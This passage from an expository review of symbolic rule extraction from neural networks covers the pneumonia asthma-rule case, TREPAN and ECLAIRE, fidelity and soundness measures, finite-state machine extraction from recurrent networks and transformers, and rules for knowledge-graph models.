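# Spurious rules and unstable concepts in symbolic rule extraction from neural networks

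## How rules are extracted from a network and how they can go wrong

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into something a person can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a finite-state machine or a short logic program. A network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and a person can't tell from reading them why it gave one answer rather than another. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine for extracting if-then rules from a simple network. The work slowed after the 1990s and picked up again with deep learning. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, counts 273 studies since 2017 that combine deep networks with symbols for explanation. In 79 of them, researchers extract a symbolic description after training, and in the rest they build the symbols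 in during training or from the start.

People mostly want such rules to check a system before relying on it. The check only helps if the rules are right, and a medical study from the 1990s shows how hard it can be to tell whether they are.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Cooper et al. (1997) reported the comparison, which included neural networks, a rule learner, logistic regression and several other methods.

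*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the networks were the most accurate models, but the project decided they were too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the patient's features. Accuracy here is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. On one set of records, the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the gap was about 0.02.

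The reason came from the rule learner, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

The records did support this, since asthmatics in the data had died less often. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017), in a set of lecture slides, adds that people with a history of asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The patient features that Caruana and colleagues list cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays, but not treatment. A model built to decide who could safely stay at home would therefore have counted asthma as a sign of low risk, even though asthmatics had died less often partly because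 they received intensive care.

The rule that asthma lowers risk came from a separate learner trained on the same patient data, not from the neural network. That the network had learned it too was an inference. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned the pattern, while the wording in the 2017 slides is "probably". The inference is a good one because logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but neither account reports a test of the network itself.

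The team could have dealt with the asthma problem by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients or by dropping the asthma feature. They ruled the networks out because they worried about what else an accurate model they could not read had learned from the same records. Caruana and colleagues imagine a network learning that pregnancy lowers risk, because pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment, and hospitals then sending these women home based on its predictions. The logistic regression model was easier to repair because its weights were visible. The team could change the weight on asthma from negative to positive, or set it to zero, and anyone could check the remaining weights for similar problems.

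Later work supports this worry. For the 2015 paper, the team trained a new kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up one curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each piece. It again contained the asthma pattern, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain. The team suspects that these patients also received early and aggressive care. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the rule learner of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned those patterns. Correcting only the asthma rule would therefore have missed them.

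### Asking the network for answers

The pneumonia team had no rules taken from the network itself, so they had to guess what it had learned. Rule extraction is meant to provide such rules.

The simplest kind of network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The top layer gives a score for each possible answer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on labelled examples. Once training stops, the network is a fixed function from inputs to answers.

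*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on such networks. Researchers traditionally classify the methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and study only its outputs, decompositional methods work through its layers, and some hybrid methods combine the two approaches. The result is a surrogate, a simpler model offered as a description of the network.

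*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced TREPAN, the classic closed-box method, in the mid-1990s. TREPAN grows a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the input. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples as the tree gets deeper, because each question splits the data again. TREPAN can avoid this shortage because the network can label any number of new examples.

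Trepan, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm for extracting a decision tree from a network, first replaces the training examples' true labels with the network's predictions. Then, at each point where the tree might branch, it generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far. It draws each feature's value at random from the values that feature takes in the training data, and the network labels the result. Once it has at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, it chooses the test that best separates the classes. A test can combine several conditions, such as requiring at least two of three to hold. The tree stops growing when every branch almost certainly holds one class, or when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

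On four tasks, TREPAN's trees gave the same answers as their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. Agreement was lowest for recognising a type of DNA sequence and highest for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The trees were also more accurate than ordinary trees grown directly from the data. For heart disease, TREPAN's trees were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for ordinary trees and 84.5% for the networks.

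Two details of the method leave room for error. TREPAN draws the features separately, so it can invent inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man, and spend part of its small tree on matching the network there. The other detail is the order in which the tree grows. TREPAN expands the branch with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Take a branch that receives half of all inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them. Its score is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. A branch that receives 2% of inputs and gets every one of them wrong scores 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The common branch goes first, and with only 15 questions to spend, the tree may never get round to the rare one. As a way of raising average agreement this is sensible. It is less so for someone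 looking for the next asthma rule.

### Working through the layers

ECLAIRE, a method from Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, uses the values inside the network as well as its answers. A toy network with one hidden layer and one output layer is enough to follow it. Let the inputs be two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 10. The hidden layer has two units:

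u = max(0, a − 5) and v = max(0, b − 7).

The output layer answers "high" if u + v is greater than 1, and "low" otherwise. ECLAIRE then goes through these steps.

1. Pass every training input through the network and record u, v and the network's answer. The true labels play no part.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the answer from u and v, and read its rules off. Suppose they are: if u > 1, then high; if u ≤ 1 and v > 1, then high; if u ≤ 1 and v ≤ 1, then low.
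3. Take the whole condition of one rule, say "u ≤ 1 and v > 1", and mark each training input as meeting it or not. Fit another tree that predicts these marks from a and b. It should come back with "a ≤ 6 and b > 8".
4. Attach the old conclusion to the new condition: if a ≤ 6 and b > 8, then high. The other two rules become "if a > 6, then high" and "if a ≤ 6 and b ≤ 8, then low".
5. In a deeper network, do this for each hidden layer separately and pool the rules. A new input gets the label that most of its matching rules vote for, and a default label if no rule matches.

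The three rules describe the network almost completely, but they fail throughout the small triangle where neither unit exceeds 1 but their sum does. For example, when a = 5.8 and b = 7.9, u is 0.8 and v is 0.9. The sum is 1.7, so the network outputs "high", but the rules give "low". The error comes from step 2, because a tree of this kind compares one number at a time with a threshold, while the network adds two numbers together. If inputs are spread evenly over the whole square, 0.5% of them fall in the triangle.

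Earlier methods of this type, DeepRED and REM-D, rewrite rules layer by layer and condition by condition, which multiplies the number of combinations. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared them with ECLAIRE on an artificial task with 1,000 points and ten features. The label is 1 when exactly one of the first two features rounds to 1 (the XOR pattern), and the other eight features are noise. On average, REM-D produced 3,337 rules, DeepRED 9,150 and ECLAIRE 87. All three matched the network on roughly 88% to 91% of test points, but a large fraction of the rules from REM-D and DeepRED had conditions on the noise features. These are clear examples of spurious rules, and the extraction method probably introduced them, since the network itself was right on 96.6% of points and ECLAIRE's rules for it seldom used the noise features.

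A closed-box tree learner did even worse on this task and found no rules. The tree caused this failure, so the result is not a strong case for looking inside the network. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) later replaced the tree with a different closed-box rule learner and matched the network on 92.4% of points with three or four rules.

### What the scores measure

Terms like "faithful" and "complete" refer to several different properties in this literature, and authors do not always use them in the same way. Here they have the following meanings.

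| Measure | Definition | The toy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of inputs in a stated test set on which the rules and the network give the same output | 99.5% if the test inputs fall evenly over the square |
| Accuracy | Share of test inputs on which the rules give the true label | Unknown, as the toy has no true labels |
| Soundness | Everything the rules derive, the network also predicts, on every possible input | Holds for both "high" rules, fails for the "low" rule |
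| Completeness | Everything the network predicts, the rules also derive, on every possible input | Fails for "high", because of the triangle |
| Coverage | Share of inputs that match at least one rule | 100% |
| Stability between runs | Repeated extraction from the same network gives the same rules | Depends on the tree learner |

Let N(x) be the network's answer to input x, R(x) the rules' answer and h(x) the correct answer. Over a test set, the rules' fidelity is 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x)) and their accuracy is 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x)).

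Soundness and completeness are different because they concern every possible input. A single counterexample, such as a = 5.8, b = 7.9, refutes them. Agreement on a finite sample of inputs cannot establish them, though researchers can check soundness by formal proof for some models, including certain networks that work on knowledge graphs. Stan and colleagues cite a 2001 view from Garcez and co-authors that rules extracted from a large network may never be complete, but that extraction should at least aim for soundness. A reader can believe each rule in a sound but incomplete set, but won't know what the set leaves out.

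Coverage matters because of the default label. When no rule matches, the method still answers, and the answer still counts towards fidelity. The closed-box tree learner that found nothing on the XOR task scored 53% this way. Lopsided data make the effect much larger. In one of the breast-cancer tasks that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, 91.3% of the samples belong to a single class, so answering with that class every time gives an accuracy of about 91%. ECLAIRE's rules had an accuracy of 88.9% and a fidelity of 89.4%. For this reason the paper leans on AUC there. (El Mekkaoui and colleagues define "completeness" as the share of inputs that the rules cover, which is coverage in the terms used here.)

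To test stability, Hemker and colleagues ran the extraction repeatedly on one network, changing only the random seed. ECLAIRE produced different rules from run to run, while their own method, CGXplain, produced the same rules every time. Stable rules are less confusing for the reader, but they can still be wrong in the same way each time. Zhou's "consistency" is looser, requiring only that rules from different training sessions classify the test examples alike.

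Hemker and colleagues also point out that when features overlap, a surrogate can reach the network's answers through different variables, which fidelity does not detect. The pneumonia records, for example, had one column for asthma and another for wheezing. A surrogate could test for wheezing where the network relies on asthma and lose very little fidelity, but a doctor reading its rules would look for the danger in the wrong column. As a partial remedy, Hemker and colleagues rank the features by importance in the rules and in the network and compare the two rankings.

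### Rules for understanding and rules for predicting

Zhou showed why a rule extraction method cannot always raise both fidelity and accuracy, although papers tend to report the two side by side as if a good method should. When the network gets a test case wrong, the rules cannot both match its output, which fidelity requires, and give the right answer, which accuracy requires. At 100% fidelity, the rules are exactly as accurate as the network.

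Zhou addressed the conflict between fidelity and accuracy by separating two purposes of rule extraction. Some people extract rules *using* a neural network because they want a readable model that predicts well. They should care about accuracy and can ignore fidelity. Others extract rules *for* a neural network, to find out how it works. They need fidelity, and for them a rule set that is more accurate than the network is a bad sign, because it must be describing something other than the network.

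Because of this distinction, the hospital in the pneumonia case should have asked for rules that reproduced the network's errors, especially the asthma error, so that it could decide whether the network was safe. Rules that corrected the asthma error would have looked better but hidden the network's flaw from the hospital.

A fidelity score depends on the test set as well as on the rules. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test cases are ordinary and 50 are rare, and that a rule agrees with the network on every ordinary case and on none of the rare ones. Its fidelity is 95%. If rare cases come to make up 40% of the test set, the rule's fidelity falls to 60%, even though neither the rule nor the network has changed. A difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift. Experiments with simplified versions of transformers, the networks behind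 today's language models, have found that it reduces fidelity.

Reporting fidelity separately for each group of cases would expose the problem, because it would be 100% for the ordinary cases and 0% for the rare ones. But somebody has to know which groups to separate. Methods that grow their rules where most of the data lie, such as TREPAN, are likely to leave their errors in the groups that nobody thought of.

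### Where an error can enter

The toy network's triangle and the noise rules on the XOR task are extraction errors, meaning that the rules misdescribe the network. Comparing the rules more closely with the network can catch these errors, at least in principle.

The asthma rule is different because the fault was in the training data. If the networks had learned the pattern and somebody had extracted it perfectly, fidelity would have been high and the rule just as dangerous. Testing accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because the asthmatics there had also gone to intensive care. It took people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics to see what was wrong. A feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task is called a shortcut. Stan and colleagues list shortcuts among the main reasons why explanations of deep networks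 can look plausible but mislead.

The words in a rule can also mislead, even when the network and the extraction are fine. Caruana and colleagues noticed that 91% of patients in the pneumonia data had a recorded heart rate of 0, which stood for "not measured, or assumed normal". Blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory test of kidney function, was coded the same way. Their model gave a lower risk to patients with a value of 0 for this test, probably because doctors do not order it for people who look well. A rule such as "if blood urea nitrogen is below 5, risk is low" would therefore seem to describe blood chemistry but would actually reflect a doctor's impression of the patient.

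Newer methods make this problem more pressing because their rules no longer start from named columns. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) picks out the units in a layer whose values best separate one class from the rest and turns each into a yes-or-no condition, such as "unit 12 is above its threshold". On a benchmark of telescope data, it matched its network 90.8% of the time with six short clauses, while ECLAIRE needed about 390 rules to reach 87.4%. But readers can't interpret a rule about unit 12 until somebody works out what the unit stands for, a step known as grounding. For text, Geng and colleagues mask a keyword and tie the condition to it if the condition switches off. This is causal evidence about that sentence, but the unit may also respond to things that aren't on the list of keywords.

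A network can learn something false about the world, and the rules extracted from it can misdescribe what it learned. Either error can occur with or without the other. The table uses a hypothetical network that has learned that, in pneumonia patients, asthma lowers the risk of death and a very high fever raises it.

| | True of untreated patients | False of untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the network** | "A fever above 41.5 °C raises risk" | "Asthma lowers risk" |
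| **Unfaithful to the network** | "Asthma raises risk" | "A fever above 41.5 °C lowers risk" |

Cases in the top right cell are not rare. On a set of home-loan applications, Hemker and colleagues extracted rules that matched the network on 92.4% of cases and the real outcome on only 71.4%. So on at least 21% of the applications, the rules and the network agreed and were both wrong. The rules described the network well, but the network predicted poorly, with an accuracy of just over 70%.

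The bottom left cell is in some ways the more dangerous one, because a doctor who reads "asthma raises risk" will accept the rule without question. A rule can end up there by chance or because someone has edited it. In logistic regression, the weights are the model, so changing the asthma weight changes the model. But if the pneumonia researchers had extracted rules from the neural network and corrected the asthma rule by hand, the network would still have recommended that asthmatics stay at home.

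## Finite-state machines read from recurrent networks

The networks described so far take in a fixed list of features all at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a string of letters, one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and at each step it computes a new one from the old one and the next symbol:

new state = g(old state, symbol).

After the last symbol, a final layer turns the hidden state into an answer, such as "accept" or "reject".

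A finite-state machine does the same job with a fixed number of states. Consider a machine that recognises the empty string and ab, abab, ababab and so on. In its start state, an "a" moves it to a waiting state, and from there a "b" moves it back. Any other letter sends it to a dead state, which it never leaves. The machine accepts a string if it ends in the start state. The sets of strings that such machines can recognise are called regular languages. A person can draw the machine and follow every path through it, which makes it an attractive surrogate for a recurrent network.

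### Clusters as states

In the early 1990s, several groups, among them Giles and colleagues, began extracting such machines from trained networks. They assumed that hidden states lying close together mean the same thing. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, describe a later version of the method, which they used for comparison with their own:

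1. Run the network on a set of strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the recorded states with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Merrill and Tsilivis set k to 20.
3. Treat each cluster as one state of the machine. The cluster that holds the network's state at the beginning of a string is the start state.
4. Mark a cluster as accepting if most of its points come from strings in the language.
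5. For each cluster and each symbol, look up where the points go next, and draw an arrow to the cluster that most of them reach.

The problem arises in step 5, which draws a single arrow even if 60% of a cluster's points go to one cluster and 40% to another. An older variant by Omlin and Giles divides each hidden unit's range into equal intervals and takes each resulting region's arrows from a single sample.

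### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that methods for extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks can return machines that the networks do not implement. The argument starts from the textbook definition of a state, under which two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. The distance between hidden states is not part of this definition, and two nearly identical hidden states can lead to different outputs ten symbols later.

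Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. A thousand starting points, all within 0.01 of a centre, were still close together after one step. By the seventh step they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. Smaller clusters only delay the split, because the distances between nearby states grow exponentially, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions. Somebody who sees only the clusters will see the same cluster lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B, and may conclude that the network is partly random when it is fully deterministic.

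Kolen's other argument concerns where the observer draws the boundaries. In the example, an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. Across wheels of every speed, the recorded strings form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because the machine would have to remember a run of any length. Describing this language requires a context-free grammar, which is more powerful. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, even a context-free grammar is not enough. The wheels are the same in both cases, so the difference in complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

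Both problems can appear even when the hidden state is a single number. Suppose that number, x, lies between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part, a rule Kolen also uses as an illustration. Starting from 0.2, x goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2. We then divide the range into equal regions and, as Omlin and Giles did, take each region's arrow from one sample, here the first value that lands in it.

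| Cut | Regions x really visits | Machine extracted | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Step 2 |
| Thirds | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, … | Step 4 |
| Quarters | 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, … | 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, … | None from this start |

Dividing the range of x into halves and into thirds gives two different machines for the same process, and both are wrong. Quarters give a loop that stays correct forever if x starts at exactly 0.2. If x starts at 0.201, its distance from the path that starts at 0.2 doubles at every step. By the eighth step x is 0.456, which is in the second quarter, but the machine predicts the first. A finer division would postpone the error but not remove it, because a deterministic finite-state machine without input always ends in a loop, while doubling from most starting points never repeats.

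Kolen's examples prove that such failures are possible but do not show how common they are, because Kolen set the three-unit network's weights by hand instead of training it, and the wheel example does not involve a network. Kolen also exempted from this criticism people who train a network only to obtain a machine and then discard the network, which in Zhou's terms is extracting rules *using* a network.

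### When a finite machine is justified

Deciding whether a trained network behaves like a finite-state machine requires a test that does not rely on clusters. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) describes one. It starts with two regions, the hidden states that the network accepts and those that it rejects. Whenever the same symbol sends points in one region to different regions, the test splits that region and repeats the process. The splitting stops if, for every region, each symbol sends all the points to a single region. Blair and Pollack proved that the resulting machine gives the same answer as the network on strings of every length, so it is sound and complete. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

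A computer has to place the hidden states on a finite grid, where the splitting always ends, so Blair and Pollack ran the procedure on a coarse grid and a fine one. A machine that stays the same size on both grids suggests that the network is regular, while one that grows sharply on the fine grid suggests that no finite machine can match what the network does. They call this strong evidence but not proof.

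They tried it on the Tomita languages, seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that Tomita published in 1982 and researchers still use as a benchmark. Each network had only two hidden units and learned from Tomita's short lists of example strings. The table gives the number of states in the largest machine when each network had learned its examples.

| Language | Strings it contains | Tomita's machine | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
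|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10, repeated | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | No 000 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 5 | 264 | 806 |

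Only the networks for languages 1 and 5 looked regular at this point. With more training, the machines extracted from the networks for languages 4 and 6 shrank to the same small ones that Tomita had found. The other three networks stayed non-regular even after 10,000 passes through the training data, so any finite machine extracted from them is an approximation, however neat it looks. For language 4, the change came abruptly between one pass and the next, when the network's weights moved by a total distance of 0.004 and the extracted machine fell from 2,564 states to 4.

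The results also show that the presence or absence of clusters is poor evidence of whether a network has learned a finite-state machine. The hidden states of the network for language 5 formed no visible clusters, yet the network apparently behaved like a seven-state machine. Conversely, in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994), untrained networks with random weights showed clear clusters. Each input symbol maps the space of hidden states into a smaller region, so strings that end in the same symbols produce nearby hidden states. For the grammar in Kolen's experiment, the last two symbols determine the correct state, so an untrained network already appears to contain the right machine.

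In a much larger study, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) later measured how often clusters match real states. They analysed 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages whose correct machines they knew. When they allowed k-means eight times as many clusters as the machine had states, every cluster corresponded to a single true state in 58% of the networks. On a scale from 0 (no mixing of states within clusters) to 1 (complete mixing), the average was only 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. With another algorithm, every cluster corresponded to a single state in 1,331 networks, but the algorithm sometimes divided 2,500 points into about 1,500 clusters, leaving many clusters with very few points.

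In the three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, mixing fell as accuracy rose. Something similar may hold for transformers, which have no recurrent state. In the 2025 paper *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, the hidden values cleanly separated the machine's states for two languages that the transformers had learned perfectly, but not for a third, where accuracy never got above 98.3%. Clustering therefore works best on networks that have already learned a regular language well. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering alone is not reliable enough for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving.

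### Extraction by queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, stopped treating clusters as the states of the final machine. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a machine from two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, requests a string on which it fails. With a trained network supplying the answers, the loop goes like this:

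1. Make a table with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns. Fill in each cell by joining the two parts, running the result through the network and recording "accept" or "reject".
2. Treat two beginnings as the same state if their rows are identical.
3. Extend each beginning by one symbol and add any new kind of row, until every arrow leads to a known state. The table now defines a complete machine.
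4. Look for a string on which the machine and the network disagree. If there is one, take an ending from it as a new column, which separates states that the table had wrongly merged, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the language is balanced brackets. At first the table's only column is the empty ending, and "(" and "((" look alike because the network rejects both. Adding ")" as a column separates them, since the network accepts "()" and rejects "(()". This test follows the definition of a state that Kolen insisted on, except that it tries a finite list of endings instead of all of them.

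Step 4 is the hard part, because nobody can compare a machine with a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues build a second, cruder machine by dividing up the hidden states, starting with a single region. They follow both machines in parallel until they disagree on a string, then run that string through the network. If the L* machine was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the crude machine was wrong, its division of the hidden states was too coarse, and they split one of its regions. They make new splits only in this second case, and they use the clusters only to find disagreements.

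This guarantees that every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed machine differ, and that every state in the final machine is there because of the network's answers to actual strings. The method therefore cannot add complexity that the network lacks, as a bad clustering can. It can still miss complexity, because the two machines may agree with each other while both differ from the network. In one experiment, the loop stopped at a two-state machine that matched the network poorly. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof of Angluin's original algorithm, but the proof assumes correct answers to equivalence queries, which a neural network cannot supply.

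For networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct machine in under two seconds each. They also tested harder languages, including balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Two networks trained on this language reached 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the extracted machine, up to a depth of eight. With counterexamples found by random sampling instead, the machines reached only depth two or three. Near the end of one run, the search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

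The most striking errors came from a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such string in 400 seconds. The test set had not revealed these errors because its strings came from the same generator as the training set.

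The email experiment never produced a usable machine. The last complete candidate had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings, and k-means produced a machine that rejected everything. But the network itself misclassifies the three strings, as anyone can confirm by running it. Kolen's warning about networks that do not behave like small machines still applies here. Query-based extraction fails visibly on such networks, because the machine keeps growing until time runs out, whereas clustering still returns a tidy diagram.

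### Merging states

Query-based extraction requires running the network on new strings throughout the process, whereas Merrill and Tsilivis worked from a fixed set of strings. They built a tree with one state for each prefix of those strings, labelled with the network's output. They then merged two states if their outputs matched and the cosine of the angle between their hidden states was above 1 − κ, where κ sets how much difference to tolerate.

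With 300 strings, this method recovered the correct machine for Tomita languages 1 to 6 in every run. For language 7, it succeeded in three of five runs and matched the network on an average of 99.62% of test strings. K-means also recovered the first six machines, but for language 7 it produced a one-state machine with 57.35% agreement, which is close to chance.

Changing κ illustrates Kolen's point about boundaries in a trained network. For language 2, κ = 0.5 merged so much that the machine accepted only the empty string. At κ = 0.01 the machine was correct but had many redundant states, and a standard procedure then reduced it to two states. The bad setting was easy to spot because the network was known to be perfect. With an unknown network, somebody would have to compare each machine with the network on fresh strings.

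Merrill and Tsilivis also found that extraction became easier when training continued after the network reached 100% accuracy. A network for language 6 scored 100% after both 2 and 20 passes through the data, but extracting the correct machine took far fewer strings after 20 passes. This may be because long training pushes each hidden unit towards −1 or +1. A network whose units take only these two values has finitely many hidden states, so it is a finite-state machine.

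Differences in training data help explain why three of Blair and Pollack's networks never became regular, while later teams extracted machines for all seven languages. Blair and Pollack trained on short lists of examples, while Merrill and Tsilivis trained on 100,000 strings with the correct answer given after every symbol. Blair and Pollack suggested that fuller training sets might keep networks from learning non-regular solutions.

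In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extended state merging to networks that read decimal numbers instead of letters. They label each arrow in the machine with a range, such as "0 to 10". The machine is guaranteed to accept every recorded sequence that the network accepted, but it may disagree with the network on other sequences. They therefore measured fidelity, which was 100% on the Tomita languages and on numerical versions of them.

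### Guarantees for newer architectures

Transformers use all earlier symbols directly instead of passing a hidden state forward, so they have no obvious states to extract. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applied the method of Weiss and colleagues, using the values just before the output layer in place of a hidden state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) also used L*. It describes the resulting state transitions as a simulation, not a true picture of how a transformer processes a language, so a machine obtained this way can match a transformer's answers without describing how the transformer produces them.

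State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network, in which each input selects a matrix that multiplies the hidden state. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) shows how to encode any finite-state machine exactly in such a model, with one matrix per symbol, and *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) gives the same guarantee for a version that needs less memory. Both results prove that suitable weights exist, but training may find others, so one still has to extract a machine from a trained model and test it.

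In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee for converting a network into an automaton, the direction that extraction needs. They convert a simplified one-layer transformer into a recurrent network and then into a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that outputs a number instead of yes or no. They bound the error on every string up to a chosen length, and cover longer strings only by assuming that those are rare. The method requires a prohibitively large table, with a row for every possible string up to that length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two already require 2.5 billion rows. They have not run the method on real transformers.

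A cheaper guarantee comes from random sampling. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replace the i-th equivalence query with a check on

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

random examples. If the whole process ends with no disagreement found, then with probability at least 1 − δ the extracted model is wrong on at most a share ε of examples drawn in the same way. For ε = δ = 0.05, the first check takes 74 examples. This is a statement about fidelity with a known margin of error, and it needs no access to the network's insides. It applies only to the kind of examples sampled and to the answers used in the comparison.

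Da Silva and Yovine show how much that restriction can hide. They extract grammars for nested languages such as balanced brackets, which no finite-state machine can recognize. The existing method for this task runs the network only on properly matched strings and assumes it rejects all others. Applied to a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the method returned exactly the two-rule textbook grammar. They then changed the method to run the transformer on unmatched strings as well. The transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 unmatched strings, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones.

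The same check found no wrongly accepted string in 24,228 probes of 15 targets that did follow such grammars, so the check itself does not produce false alarms. Each of the 9,535 acceptances is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the transformer follows the two-rule grammar. They do not mean that the transformer accepts 79% of all unmatched strings, because the learning algorithm chose which ones to try.

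## Knowledge-graph models that do not obey their extracted rules

A finite-state machine describes a network that reads strings. Other networks read knowledge graphs, which are collections of simple facts about things and the links between them. Search engines, recommendation systems and fraud detectors use such graphs. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, give a small example with three facts: Dostoevsky wrote *Crime and Punishment*, Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*, and the user likes *Crime and Punishment*. Now apply this rule:

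if x wrote y, x wrote z, and the user likes y, then recommend z.

The rule adds a new fact, a recommendation for *The Idiot*. Rules like this are written in Datalog, a logical language for databases. The variables can stand for anything in the graph, and two of them can stand for the same thing, so this rule also adds a recommendation for *Crime and Punishment*.

Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, and neural networks are often used to predict the missing links, a task called link prediction. Researchers often extract Datalog rules from these networks to explain their predictions. But in Datalog, one match is enough to trigger a rule, and as long as the rules don't contain "not", adding facts to the graph never removes a conclusion. A neural network's predictions may depend on the number of matches or disappear when facts are added, and in either case ordinary Datalog rules cannot describe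 the network exactly.

### Rules that ignore how often they match

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary diagnosis model to show how extracted rules can misrepresent a model. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. Suppose the extracted rule is "if x has a symptom that can indicate y, then x has y". This rule predicts flu, but it also predicts tuberculosis, which the model does not, so the rule is unsound. A better rule also requires contact with someone who has the disease. If the extraction misses that rule, the flu prediction has no explanation and the rule set is incomplete.

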